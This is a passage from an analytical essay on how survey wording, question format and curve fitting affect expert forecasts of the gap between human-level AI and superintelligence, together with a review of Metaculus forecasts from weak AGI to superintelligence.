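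Nakamura and colleagues go too far when they write that joint answers do not occur at all with everyday statements. López-Astorga and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that used statements such as "If Greece leaves the Euro then Italy will too". On average, people's ratings were closer to their own conditional probability on 1.9 trials out of three and to their own joint probability on the other 1.1.

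A different shortcut may matter more for takeoff. In 2015 Khemlani and colleagues asked 43 people about real future events in almost the same form as the surveys. One question asked how likely a substantial decrease in terrorism was in the next ten years, "assuming that a nuclear weapon will be used in a terrorist attack". On 63% of trials, according to the review, people took their ordinary forecast for the outcome and adjusted it slightly. If the researcher in the example above did the same, she would start from her ordinary forecast of a fast takeoff, which is only 15% because a fast takeoff cannot happen without HLMI. A small upward adjustment might bring her to 20%, still well short of 30%. Johnson-Laird helped develop the theory that predicts this shortcut and co-wrote the review, so other psychologists might classify the same answers differently.

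Dividing the answers by the chance of HLMI can't correct for the problem either, because people are poor at estimating joint probabilities. Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, asked 39 people about 16 pairs of real possibilities. On average they gave a 47% chance that the United States would sign the Kyoto Protocol, a 42% chance that global temperatures would pass a point of no return within a century, and a 44% chance of both, although two events together cannot be likelier than either one alone. The experimenters think people often average the two probabilities instead of multiplying them. Someone who averaged 50% for HLMI and 30% for a fast takeoff would answer 40%, which is too high rather than too low.

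The method that Over and colleagues used would work for AI. A survey could ask people to divide 100 points among three outcomes: HLMI never arrives, HLMI arrives and superintelligence follows within thirty years, and HLMI arrives but superintelligence does not follow in that time. Someone who answers 50, 15 and 35 gives superintelligence a 30% chance of following within thirty years if HLMI arrives, because 15 ÷ (15 + 35) is 30%. Researchers could ask a second random group the usual "assume HLMI exists" question and check whether its answers matched. Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran an experiment about AI, which AI Impacts cites, but it varied the format in which people gave probabilities of extinction, not whether they had to assume anything.

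### Picturing the outcome

When people assume that something exists, they usually picture it, and picturing an event can make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments on this. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted.

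*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) lists several other studies with similar results. In one, homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe later. The usual explanation is that people judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind. An event they struggle to picture could then come to seem less likely.

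Repeatedly imagining a future event may strengthen belief in it only when people are unsure it will happen. In *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*, Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) had people imagine events in their own lives over the coming month, three times each, and rate after each attempt how strongly they believed the event would happen. Belief did not change among 32 people who imagined events that either fitted their plans or clashed with them. Another 69 people imagined some events they were sure about and some they were not. Their belief rose only for the uncertain events, where the odds of a higher rating were 75% greater after the third attempt than after the first. The increase disappeared once the researchers controlled for how easy the event had become to imagine or how detailed it had become.

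If the same holds for AI, imagining a fast takeoff would sway researchers with no settled view but not firm sceptics. Few AI researchers have thought about the subject at length, so many could be open to the effect. But a respondent who pictures only HLMI, and comes to think it likelier, has no reason to change her takeoff answer, because the question already assumes that HLMI exists. Her answer could shift if she also pictures what happens afterwards. AI Impacts' argument item describes such a sequence, from AI doing nearly all research to technology advancing ten times faster. No item describes decades of slow improvement after HLMI. This could be one reason respondents gave the argument about even odds but gave a dramatic speed-up within two years only a 20% chance.

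Splitting an event into parts can also raise the total of people's estimates. Tversky and Koehler's support theory, as López-Astorga and colleagues summarise it, predicts that people's estimates for deaths from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes will add up to more than their estimate for deaths from natural causes as a whole. Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2019) asked people how likely it was that an everyday "if" statement was true together with each of four cases in which both events happen, neither happens, or only one or the other does. Only one of the four cases can occur, but the average answers were 80%, 64%, 35% and 28%, which add up to 207%. The reviewers attribute this to the shortcut of adjusting an ordinary forecast rather than to the splitting itself. When the experimenters told people that their answers had to add up to 100%, the excess disappeared, though the cases kept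 the same order.

A takeoff survey would probably get a higher total probability if it split a single "within two years" box into separate boxes for under six months, six to twelve months, and one to two years. Someone who would have put 10% in the single box might put 5% in each of the three, for a total of 15%. The existing surveys avoid this problem by asking for the chance of the whole interval.

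### One answer for many arrival dates

The surveys say only that HLMI will exist "at some point", so even a respondent who handles the assumption perfectly gives an average over possible arrival dates. In symbols:

P(G ≤ g | T₀ < ∞) = Σ wₜ qₜ

Here qₜ is the probability that the gap is no longer than g if HLMI arrives in year t. The weight wₜ is the probability that HLMI arrives in year t, given that it arrives at all, so the weights add up to 1.

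Suppose two researchers, Dina and Emil, both think that HLMI will arrive in either 2035 or 2075. They agree that the chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI is 10% if HLMI arrives in 2035 and 40% if it arrives in 2075, when there would be far more computing power to run it on. Dina thinks the early date is 80% likely, so her overall answer is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. Emil thinks it is 20% likely, so his is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%. They disagree only about when HLMI will come, but their answers make Emil look like a much stronger believer in fast takeoff.

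The same arithmetic applies to the AI Impacts takeoff medians, which did not change in 2023 although researchers had come to expect HLMI sooner. Giving more weight to the early date should have lowered their two-year answers if most of them thought like Dina and Emil, or raised those answers if most thought early arrivals would bring faster takeoffs. The medians could have stayed the same because researchers saw no link between the date and the speed, or because they never took an average and simply pictured HLMI arriving at some vague time in the future. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey's scenarios left unclear what the hypothetical AI could do and when it would exist.

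There is some evidence that forecasters' answers depend on when they are told to assume AGI arrives. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) asks for a separate forecast for each of five arrival periods. On October 28, 2025, the site displayed three of these forecasts beside casens's question, based on 104 forecasters: 53% for an arrival between October 2022 and the end of 2024, 40% for 2025 to 2029, and 29% for the 2030s. A forecaster who accepted the last two figures and thought those periods equally likely would answer 34.5% if asked about AGI arriving in either period. If the forecaster thought the earlier period three times as likely as the later one, the answer would be about 37%.

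The 53% deserves little weight. That period had ended ten months earlier, so the figure probably dates from when AGI before 2025 still seemed possible. The drop from 40% to 29% is better evidence, though the same people may not have forecast both periods. In November 2025 the question's page showed figures falling from 50% for the earliest periods to 15% for 2060 to 2099, but they were under the heading "My Prediction" and may not be the crowd's forecast. The question is also about danger rather than speed. Forecasters may think an early AGI would be riskier because people would have had less time to prepare, and still expect takeoff to last equally long whenever it starts.

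### Respondents who reject the premise

Some researchers refuse to answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people AI Impacts invited in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that he liked some of them but that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". One of his objections was that some questions required people to assume HLMI, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. He thought almost any result from those questions could support alarming conclusions. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and wanted funding for research that would assess each risk and benefit.

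Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. This defends the topic but doesn't answer the objection to the assumption. The obvious answer is that researchers can suppose HLMI exists without believing it will, and can give a low number if they think progress would be slow afterwards. Dietterich's point about how people use the results is stronger. A 60% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI sounds alarming if a headline leaves out "of HLMI".

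Refusals like this one are hard to count. AI Impacts kept its invitation vague, describing the topic as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have declined because of particular questions. About 15% of those who opened the questionnaire and looked at questions left without answering any. In 2024 the organisers added a link for people to explain why they were not taking part. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did so, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent harm they expected from such research. Others decline for reasons unrelated to the premise. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she generally ignores requests for extra work from strangers.

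A very small informal poll suggested to Grace that about 10% of non-respondents might have avoided the survey because of their opinions. She doubts the figure is that high, and thinks the effect would be small even if it were. Arithmetic supports her second point. Ten percent of non-respondents is about 9% of everyone invited. If that 9% would all have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the median for everyone invited would be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers. Since those answers cluster on round numbers, the published median might not change.

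In 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one survey question reached the final page. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even the most-skipped of these, about when AI could do the job of an AI researcher, had a 90% response rate. Most participants who doubt the premise of the takeoff questions must therefore be entering a number anyway.

People can answer sensibly from an assumption they doubt. In a 1929 footnote, which López-Astorga and colleagues quote, Ramsey wrote that for someone certain that p is false, asking what follows from p can only be "a question about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses". A researcher who thinks HLMI is impossible may still answer from their views about how quickly software improves once machines write it. But another may enter 0% as a protest, and readers of the data could not tell that answer from a considered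 judgement that takeoff will be slow.

Nakamura and colleagues provide some evidence of how people respond when a form doesn't list this objection as an answer. They asked participants to suppose that a chip was round, then asked them whether "If the chip is square, then it is black" was true or false. When the form also offered "neither true nor false", 63% of the Chinese students and 54% of the Japanese students chose it for both a black round chip and a white one. When the form offered only "true" and "false", no students wrote in a third answer for both chips, and 48% of the Chinese students and 43% of the Japanese students chose "false" for both.

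Doubters who enter 0% in protest could noticeably lower an average. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the mean answer for the chance of superintelligence within thirty years was 62%. If the 28 people who ticked "never" for a 90% chance of HLMI had all entered 0%, the mean for everyone else would have been about 74%. That is the most extreme case, and some of the 28 probably gave ordinary answers. A box for "I do not think HLMI is possible" beside the takeoff item would let researchers report the doubters separately, without making them either give a number or skip the question.

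## Fixed intervals or fixed probabilities: the experiment and its meaning for takeoff

Respondents who accept the assumption still have to express their view of takeoff in numbers, and the question's format affects the numbers they give. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects among the limits of expert surveys. The best evidence on fixed intervals and fixed probabilities comes from questions about when HLMI will arrive, because AI Impacts asked those questions in both formats. It asked about takeoff in only one format, so the effect on takeoff answers is an inference.

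### The experiment inside the surveys

Grace and colleagues assigned each participant to one format at random, with equal odds. In the 2023 survey, 875 people answered the HLMI question in the fixed-probability format and 837 in the fixed-interval format, which asked about 10, 20 and 40 years. Most of the survey's other fixed-interval questions end at 50 years. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey, and the researchers kept it to compare results over time.

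To compare the two groups, the researchers fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers. A gamma curve rises from 0% on the survey date towards 100% and has two adjustable parameters, shape and scale. The researchers chose the curve that minimized the squared errors in probability for each person, then averaged everyone's curves year by year and noted when the average reached 50%.

The average reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probability group and after 34 years in the fixed-interval group. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups, which separately would have given 2040 and 2057. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift still seems real, because both surveys used both formats and even the 34-year forecast is shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

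The raw answers differ by the same factor of two, so curve fitting did not create the difference. The median fixed-probability respondent expected a 50% chance of HLMI after 20 years, while the median fixed-interval respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years. A gamma curve usually can't pass through all three of a person's points, and some of the fits are poor. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve implies 99.98%. But curves flexible enough to match every answer barely changed the combined results.

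The 2016 and 2022 surveys found a difference in the same direction. For 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a regression of the logarithm of each person's median number of years until HLMI on question format, with controls for gender, seniority, citations and region. The coefficient for the fixed-probability format was −0.341, which means that respondents given that format predicted times about 29% shorter (e^−0.341 ≈ 0.71). The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). Format also affected answers to every other prediction question in that survey.

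Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, repeated the comparison in 2019 with 289 researchers. They used an easier milestone, when machines collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They report that the fixed-probability format shortened timelines by 57%, but their coefficient of −0.570 is also on a logarithmic scale, so the reduction is about 43%. They ask anyone who cites the result to add that it would not be statistically significant after a Holm correction, a stricter standard for studies that test many variables at once.

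They also recontacted 49 people from the 2016 survey. Those who answered in the fixed-interval format had changed their HLMI forecasts significantly since 2016 (p = 0.03), while those in the fixed-probability format had not (p = 0.86). The groups were tiny, but format may affect both the dates a survey reports and whether it detects a change of opinion.

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference in median forecasts between the two formats (p = 0.882). They asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it can perceive and feel from its own point of view, and fitted a curve to each person's answers. So the fixed-interval format doesn't always produce later dates, even among researchers who publish at the same kinds of conferences.

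### Why the answers differ

The raw 2023 answers help narrow down the explanations. In the fixed-probability format, the median times for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 5, 20 and 50 years for HLMI, and 40, 70 and 100 years for full automation of labor (FAOL). Linear interpolation between those points gives a rough probability for each date that the other group saw.

| Milestone | Years ahead | Fixed-interval group's median answer | Fixed-probability group, read off the line |
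|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10 | 10% | 23% |
| HLMI | 20 | 30% | 50% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 77% |
| FAOL | 50 | 10% | 23% |

The fixed-interval group gave the lower probability in every row. A good explanation should therefore account for the difference at both early and late dates, and for both FAOL and HLMI.

One possible explanation is that people spread probability too evenly over the options on a form. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) ran five studies in which they divided the same range of possibilities in different ways. People's probabilities tended towards equal shares for each option, whatever the options were. Fox and Clemen think people start from equal shares and then adjust too little. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but experts in decision analysis showed it too.

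On the HLMI form, the dates 10, 20 and 40 years divide the future into four periods. Spreading the probability equally over them would give 25%, 50% and 75% by those dates, almost exactly what the fixed-probability group's answers imply, so a pull towards equal shares should have left the two groups in near agreement. For FAOL, equal shares would give 75% by the last date, so the pull should have made the fixed-interval group's forecasts earlier, but they were later. The explanation works better for milestones that people expect soon. For the job of retail salesperson, the median fixed-interval answer at 20 years was 50%, which matches equal shares, while about 85% of the fixed-probability group expected at least a 50% chance by then.

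A second candidate is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen or started from. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, tested it on these two formats. One group gave 10% or 90% points for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Beijing. A second group saw the first group's median answers and judged the odds that each was above the true value. Odds of 9 to 1 would have been consistent with the first group's answers, but the median was 3 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to the second group anchoring on the stated value or on even odds.

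Anchoring on even odds would raise low probabilities and lower high ones. That could explain why the fixed-interval group gave HLMI only a 50% chance within 40 years, but it would also have put their 10-year probability above 23%, and they gave 10%. Anchoring on the dates does not explain the FAOL forecasts. If the dates on the form had led people to think of 10 to 50 years as the natural range, they should have expected FAOL sooner.

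Overconfidence is the third candidate. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked people factual questions and had them give ranges they were, say, 80% sure contained the answers. The ranges were much too narrow, in some cases only 40% as wide as they should have been. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found that this overconfidence almost disappeared when people instead judged the probability that a given range contained the answer. They suggest that people draw on a small sample of remembered cases. A small sample gives a fair idea of what share of cases fall inside a range, but it tends to understate how widely cases vary.

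If overconfidence explains the HLMI results, the fixed-probability group would have put its 10% and 90% points too close together. The fixed-interval group would then give higher probabilities at early dates and lower ones at late dates, with similar answers in the middle. That happened in the survey on subjective experience, where the fixed-interval group gave a 25% chance by 2034 and 70% by 2100, while the fixed-probability answers imply about 18% and 90%. For HLMI, the fixed-interval group gave lower probabilities at the early date too. Overconfidence can therefore explain some of the difference at late dates, but not the shift in the whole curve.

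Two simpler explanations could account for lower fixed-interval answers, though Grace and colleagues tested neither. The first is that doubters who are asked for a number of years may answer as if HLMI were certain to arrive, which would make the fixed-interval answers lower by comparison at every date. Respondents could type "never", which the researchers recorded as 100 million years, but the form did not suggest it. Dreksler and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own survey, which did not allow "never". But the two formats agreed in that survey, so this explanation probably does not account for the whole difference.

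The other possibility is that some people misread the fixed-interval boxes as separate periods and split 100% among them. Someone who misreads them this way and writes 20%, 30% and 50% is certain that HLMI will arrive within 40 years, but the researchers would record a 50% chance. People do make this mistake. In 2023, about 200 people gave probabilities that fell as the dates got later, which is impossible for a running total, and the researchers discarded those answers. They also discarded answers that added up to 100% if the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. A person who misread the boxes but whose numbers always rose would have passed both checks. Even so, this mistake could explain only the lower answers for later dates, because the answer for the first date is the same on either reading.

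### Which format is more accurate

Laboratory evidence slightly favours fixed intervals. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) had people describe their uncertainty about the same kinds of quantities both by giving values for fixed probabilities and by giving probabilities for fixed values. The fixed-value method did slightly but consistently better on accuracy, precision and internal consistency. It was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

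Both formats can still produce poorly calibrated estimates. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the first group was overconfident, since outcomes it had given a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. The second group was too cautious. Outcomes it had given an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time.

None of this shows that 34 years is a better forecast for HLMI than 17. The laboratory questions had answers that experimenters could check, and the differences in accuracy were small compared with the twofold gap between these forecasts. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know which format is more accurate, and they give both equal weight. Zhang and colleagues call for research on the question.

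Some evidence could come from the narrower milestones in the surveys, which researchers also forecast in both formats. AI has now reached several of them, such as writing simple Python code. If only those milestones were scored, the format with earlier dates would almost automatically win, because they are the ones that came early. A fair comparison would include every milestone and count the unreached ones as "not yet". Zhang and colleagues counted milestones this way, though not by format. By January 2022 AI had reached two of the 2016 milestones, while the forecasts implied about four, with a plausible range of one to seven.

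### From two percentages to a median gap

Readers of the takeoff results often want a single typical gap instead of two probabilities, and getting one requires a curve. One common choice is the lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the gap follows a bell curve:

P(G ≤ g) = Φ((ln g − μ) / σ)

Here Φ is the running total of the standard bell curve, σ sets how spread out the gaps are, and the median gap is e to the power μ. The median answers for superintelligence in 2022 and 2023 were 10% within 2 years and 60% within 30. The standard bell curve reaches 10% at −1.282 and 60% at 0.253, which gives two equations:

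(ln 2 − μ) / σ = −1.282

(ln 30 − μ) / σ = 0.253

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives σ = 2.708 / 1.535 = 1.764. Then μ = 3.401 − 0.253 × 1.764 = 2.954, so the median gap is about 19 years.

Engineers often use a different curve, the Weibull, for the time until a part fails:

P(G ≤ g) = 1 − exp(−(g / λ)ᵏ)

The same two answers give k = 0.80 and λ = 33.5 years, with a median of about 21 years. Because k is below 1, the chance that superintelligence arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, falls as time passes after HLMI.

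| Median answers | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Lognormal median | Weibull median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, Grace and colleagues, 2022 and 2023 | 10% | 60% | 19 years | 21 years |
| Superintelligence, same item, 2016 | 10% | 50% | 30 years | 30 years |
| Superintelligence, Müller and Bostrom | 10% | 75% | 12 years | 14 years |
| Tenfold speed-up, Grace and colleagues, all three surveys | 20% | 80% | 8 years | 9 years |

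The choice of curve barely affects the median, because the median lies between the two points that respondents supplied, but it matters a great deal beyond 30 years. Fitted to the same answers of 10% and 60%, the lognormal curve reaches 90% at about 184 years and the Weibull at 95, so neither figure is strong evidence of what respondents believe.

Both curves also assume that superintelligence eventually follows HLMI. If there is instead a 20% chance that it never does, and a lognormal curve describes the other 80%, the median falls only slightly, to about 18 years, but the curve never reaches 90%.

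The median is much more sensitive to the thirty-year answer. Between 2016 and 2022, that answer rose from 50% to 60%, and the implied median fell from 30 years to 19. Since answers cluster on round numbers, a small change of opinion or a slightly different sample could shift the implied median by a decade.

### Whose median it is

The 19 years describe a curve through two group medians, and perhaps no respondent holds that view. The median two-year answer and the median thirty-year answer can come from different people. Three invented respondents show how far this can mislead:

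| | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Median gap on their own lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 10% | 95% | 7 years |
| Goran | 40% | 60% | 8 years |
| Hana | 1% | 5% | Thousands of years |
| Median of each column of answers | 10% | 60% | 19 years |

Two of the three expect a gap of under ten years, and the third hardly expects superintelligence at all, so none of them expects a gap close to 19 years. The median of their individual gaps is 8 years.

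Survey answers vary enough for this to matter. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in 2016 the middle half of respondents gave a 1% to 25% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI. Analysts could avoid the problem by fitting a curve to each person's pair of answers and then taking the median, as researchers already do for the HLMI date. They would have to decide how to treat people who gave the same probability for both intervals and people who wrote 0%, since neither curve can be exactly zero after two years.

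### How the choice of intervals could change the answer

The conversion also assumes that people's answers would fit the same curve if the survey had named other intervals. If it had asked about 5 and 15 years, someone whose views follow the lognormal curve with a median of 19 years would answer 22% and 44%. But a respondent who relies on stock answers might write 10% and 60% again, and both the lognormal and the Weibull curve would then give a median of about 13 years. With intervals of 10 and 100 years, the same percentages would give a lognormal median of 68 years.

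Most people would probably adjust their answers somewhat. If they moved halfway from 10% and 60% towards the consistent answers for 5 and 15 years, they would give about 16% and 52%, and the median would be 14 years. Müller and Bostrom's result is less sensitive to the choice of intervals. If their respondents had repeated 10% and 75% for 5 and 15 years, the lognormal median would have fallen from 12 years to 10.

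Müller and Bostrom used the same intervals as AI Impacts, 2 and 30 years, so the surveys can't show how much people would adjust their probabilities if the intervals changed. The only hint that people might not adjust much is that the median probability for the two-year interval was 10% in both, despite their different definitions of HLMI.

### What the HLMI experiment implies for takeoff

Grace and colleagues report using both formats for questions about narrow tasks, HLMI and occupations, but not for those about takeoff. The 2022 questionnaire likewise has two versions of the HLMI question but only 2-year and 30-year boxes for takeoff. These surveys therefore don't directly test how format affects takeoff forecasts.

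If the effect carried over from HLMI dates, people asked for times instead of probabilities would expect a faster takeoff. The fixed-probability format shortened the forecast time to HLMI by 29% in 2016, 43% in Zhang and colleagues' survey and 50% in 2023. The same reductions would cut a 19-year median gap to between 10 and 14 years. This is a rough guess, because the survey on subjective experience found no effect and the takeoff questions use two widely separated intervals, while the HLMI question used three.

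The guess also depends on why the two formats give different answers. If the fixed-probability wording leads people to name a year for something they think may never happen, the effect on takeoff estimates could be large, because many respondents doubt that superintelligence will follow HLMI at all. In that case, the shorter gap would be less accurate.

The other explanations would call for different corrections. The intervals of 2 and 30 years divide the time after HLMI into three periods, and equal shares would give 33% and 67%. If respondents leaned towards equal shares, their true probabilities of superintelligence are lower than the ones they gave for both intervals, and they expect a slower takeoff than their answers suggest. If they leaned towards even odds, their true probability is below 10% for 2 years and above 60% for 30, so they are more confident than they appear that takeoff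 will take between 2 and 30 years. Both the direction and the size of any correction are therefore uncertain.

### A test for takeoff

A direct test would randomly assign respondents to different versions of the superintelligence question, all with the same definitions. One group would give probabilities for 2 and 30 years, as now. Another would give probabilities for 5 and 15 years, which would show whether people stick to the same percentages. A third would give the times by which superintelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of following HLMI, with a "never" box beside each. If the third group gave shorter gaps, a fourth group with the same questions but no "never" box would show how much of the difference comes from the wording rather than the box.

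Such a test should easily detect a halving of the gap with two groups of 130 people, if opinions about takeoff vary no more than opinions about HLMI did. In 2016, with about 260 answers on HLMI, the standard error of the format effect was 0.17 on the logarithmic scale, and a halving is a difference of 0.69 on that scale. An effect of 29% would be only about twice the standard error, so researchers would need several times as many people to measure it well.

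The existing data allow a weaker check. Just before the takeoff item, participants forecast the date of human-level AI in one of the two formats, assigned at random. If the two groups' takeoff probabilities differ by more than random variation would explain, then the format of the earlier question influenced answers to the takeoff item. That would not show how people would answer if the takeoff item itself asked for times.

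Finding out which format is more accurate is harder, because nobody can score a takeoff forecast before takeoff. Researchers could instead test forecasts of shorter gaps with the same structure, such as the months between the first AI system to score 50% on a new benchmark and the first to score 90%. Forecasters would use one format or the other to make predictions for a few dozen benchmarks before either event. Researchers would then score each person's whole curve, including for benchmarks on which no system had yet reached 90%. Forecasters who did well on gaps of a few months might still do badly on gaps of decades, but the results would at least be about AI, unlike the laboratory evidence.

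## Metaculus: months from weak AGI to superintelligence

Forecasters on Metaculus each submit a full probability distribution, so they don't have to choose between fixed intervals and fixed probabilities. Their difficulty is with the starting event, which is an AI system passing a checklist of tests written in early 2020. By the summer of 2026, AI had advanced beyond most of those tests, but the question about when a system would pass the checklist was still open.

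Two Metaculus questions ask how many months will pass between weak AGI and superintelligence. The older one, from 2020, asks about the first superintelligent oracle, an AI that answers questions but does not act in the world. The newer one, by casens, asks about superintelligent AI. It opened on December 30, 2021 and uses the definition of weak AGI from Anthony's question about when weak AGI will arrive.

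Unlike weak AGI, superintelligent AI has no set test, so the newer question relies on media coverage and historians' judgement to date its arrival. Historians could take years to agree, though they might then settle on a date well in the past.

### Four tests for one system

| Test | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass for human in conversations of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal |
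| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on a difficult set, such as Winogrande |
| SAT mathematics | Match the 75th percentile of students, working from images of the exam pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Learn this Atari game from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", an AI system has to work out that "it" refers to the trophy. Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 platform game that gives players very few rewards, which made it hard for AI that learns by trial and error.

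One "unified" system has to pass all four. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe its progress in the game. According to the wording Matuschak reproduces, this requirement is meant to exclude a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems".

The mathematics requirement is no longer an obstacle. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in 2023, well above the required percentile. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems achieved a perfect 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. The limit on training data is harder to meet. In the comments on a Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet that every current language model had SAT questions somewhere in its training data, and doubted that anyone would remove them to satisfy Metaculus. The market's creator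 avoided this problem by relying on expert consensus instead of the strict criteria.

GPT-4 fell just short on Winogrande, with 87.5%. Current models would almost certainly pass, but their developers now have little reason to report results on such an old test. In a 2025 Turing test, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time after five-minute text conversations. Nobody can now win the Loebner Prize's silver medal, which was never awarded, because the contest last ran in 2019. The criteria require only a test "of the type" that would win the medal, so Metaculus could accept another contest, but someone would have to organise one.

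The remaining requirement is the video game, Montezuma's Revenge. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that the game was keeping the weak AGI question open, though the language model GPT-3 and DeepMind's game-playing system Agent57 had "resolved [it] in spirit" in 2020. But GPT-3 and Agent57 were separate systems, and Agent57 needed the equivalent of decades of play. The essay also reports that Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a computer by looking at the screen, struggled with spatial relationships.

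Newer models are much better at games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar games when it could carry forward only notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person tested. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the same model finished Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game, for $571 in usage fees. Neither result is from Montezuma's Revenge, which demands precise timing, but the two make it likely that a current model could pass that test within 100 hours.

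If so, the date of weak AGI may depend mostly on when somebody puts one system through all four tests and persuades the site's administrators that it met the conditions. That date could move by years without any difference in the technology, which would change the measured length of takeoff. Suppose a capable system is created in October 2026 and demonstrated in October 2028, and superintelligence arrives in October 2029. The gap is 36 months from creation but 12 months from demonstration. The title of casens's question says "created", which favours counting from creation, but administrators would then have to decide which earlier model could have passed tests that nobody gave it.

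Forecasts about the game alone also suggest it was not the main obstacle. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a limit of 30 minutes, far stricter than 100 hours. In August 2025 its median was February 28, 2026, about a year and a half before the median for weak AGI. Only 61 people had forecast, though, and they still put a quarter of the probability before March 27, 2025, which had already passed. Some had probably not looked at the question in a while.

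### The forecasts since 2024

| Date | Median date of weak AGI | Months to an oracle | Months to superintelligent AI | Middle half of the forecast for superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | April 2028 | 20.8 | About 48 | |
| November 2024 | October 2027 | 19.7 | 42.2 | 12.1 to 141.6 |
| July 2025 | | | 29.9 | 8.2 to 120 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | 22.4 | 32.8 | 9.5 to 135 |
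| Summer 2026 | September 2027 | | 28.1 | 8.5 to 117 |

The median forecast for the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence fell by more than a third between autumn 2024 and July 2025 and has changed little since. The number of forecasters rose from 283 in November 2024 to 357 in the summer of 2026, so new forecasters may account for some of the change. The change is also much smaller than the uncertainty in the forecast. The 2026 forecast gives a one in four chance that superintelligence follows within about eight months and a one in four chance that it takes almost ten years or longer.

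People who expect superintelligence never to follow weak AGI can put their probability in the top category, more than 600 months. In casens's question, that category's share rose from 10.7% in November 2024 to 12.1% in July 2025, while the median fell by a year. The crowd had come to expect a shorter gap without becoming more confident that superintelligence would follow at all. The share for a gap of less than about a day fell from 2.1% to 1.2%.

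Interpolating between the quartiles of the 2026 Metaculus forecast gives roughly a 45% chance of superintelligence within two years of weak AGI. The median researcher in the AI Impacts surveys gave a 10% chance that AI would be "vastly better" than people at all professions within two years of HLMI. These figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different stages of progress. What Metaculus calls superintelligent AI is close to HLMI, which is where the AI Impacts forecast starts. A person could expect Metaculus's superintelligence 28 months after weak AGI and still expect many more years to pass before AI was vastly better than people at all professions. The Metaculus figure is closer to a forecast of how long the last stage of progress to human-level AI will take.

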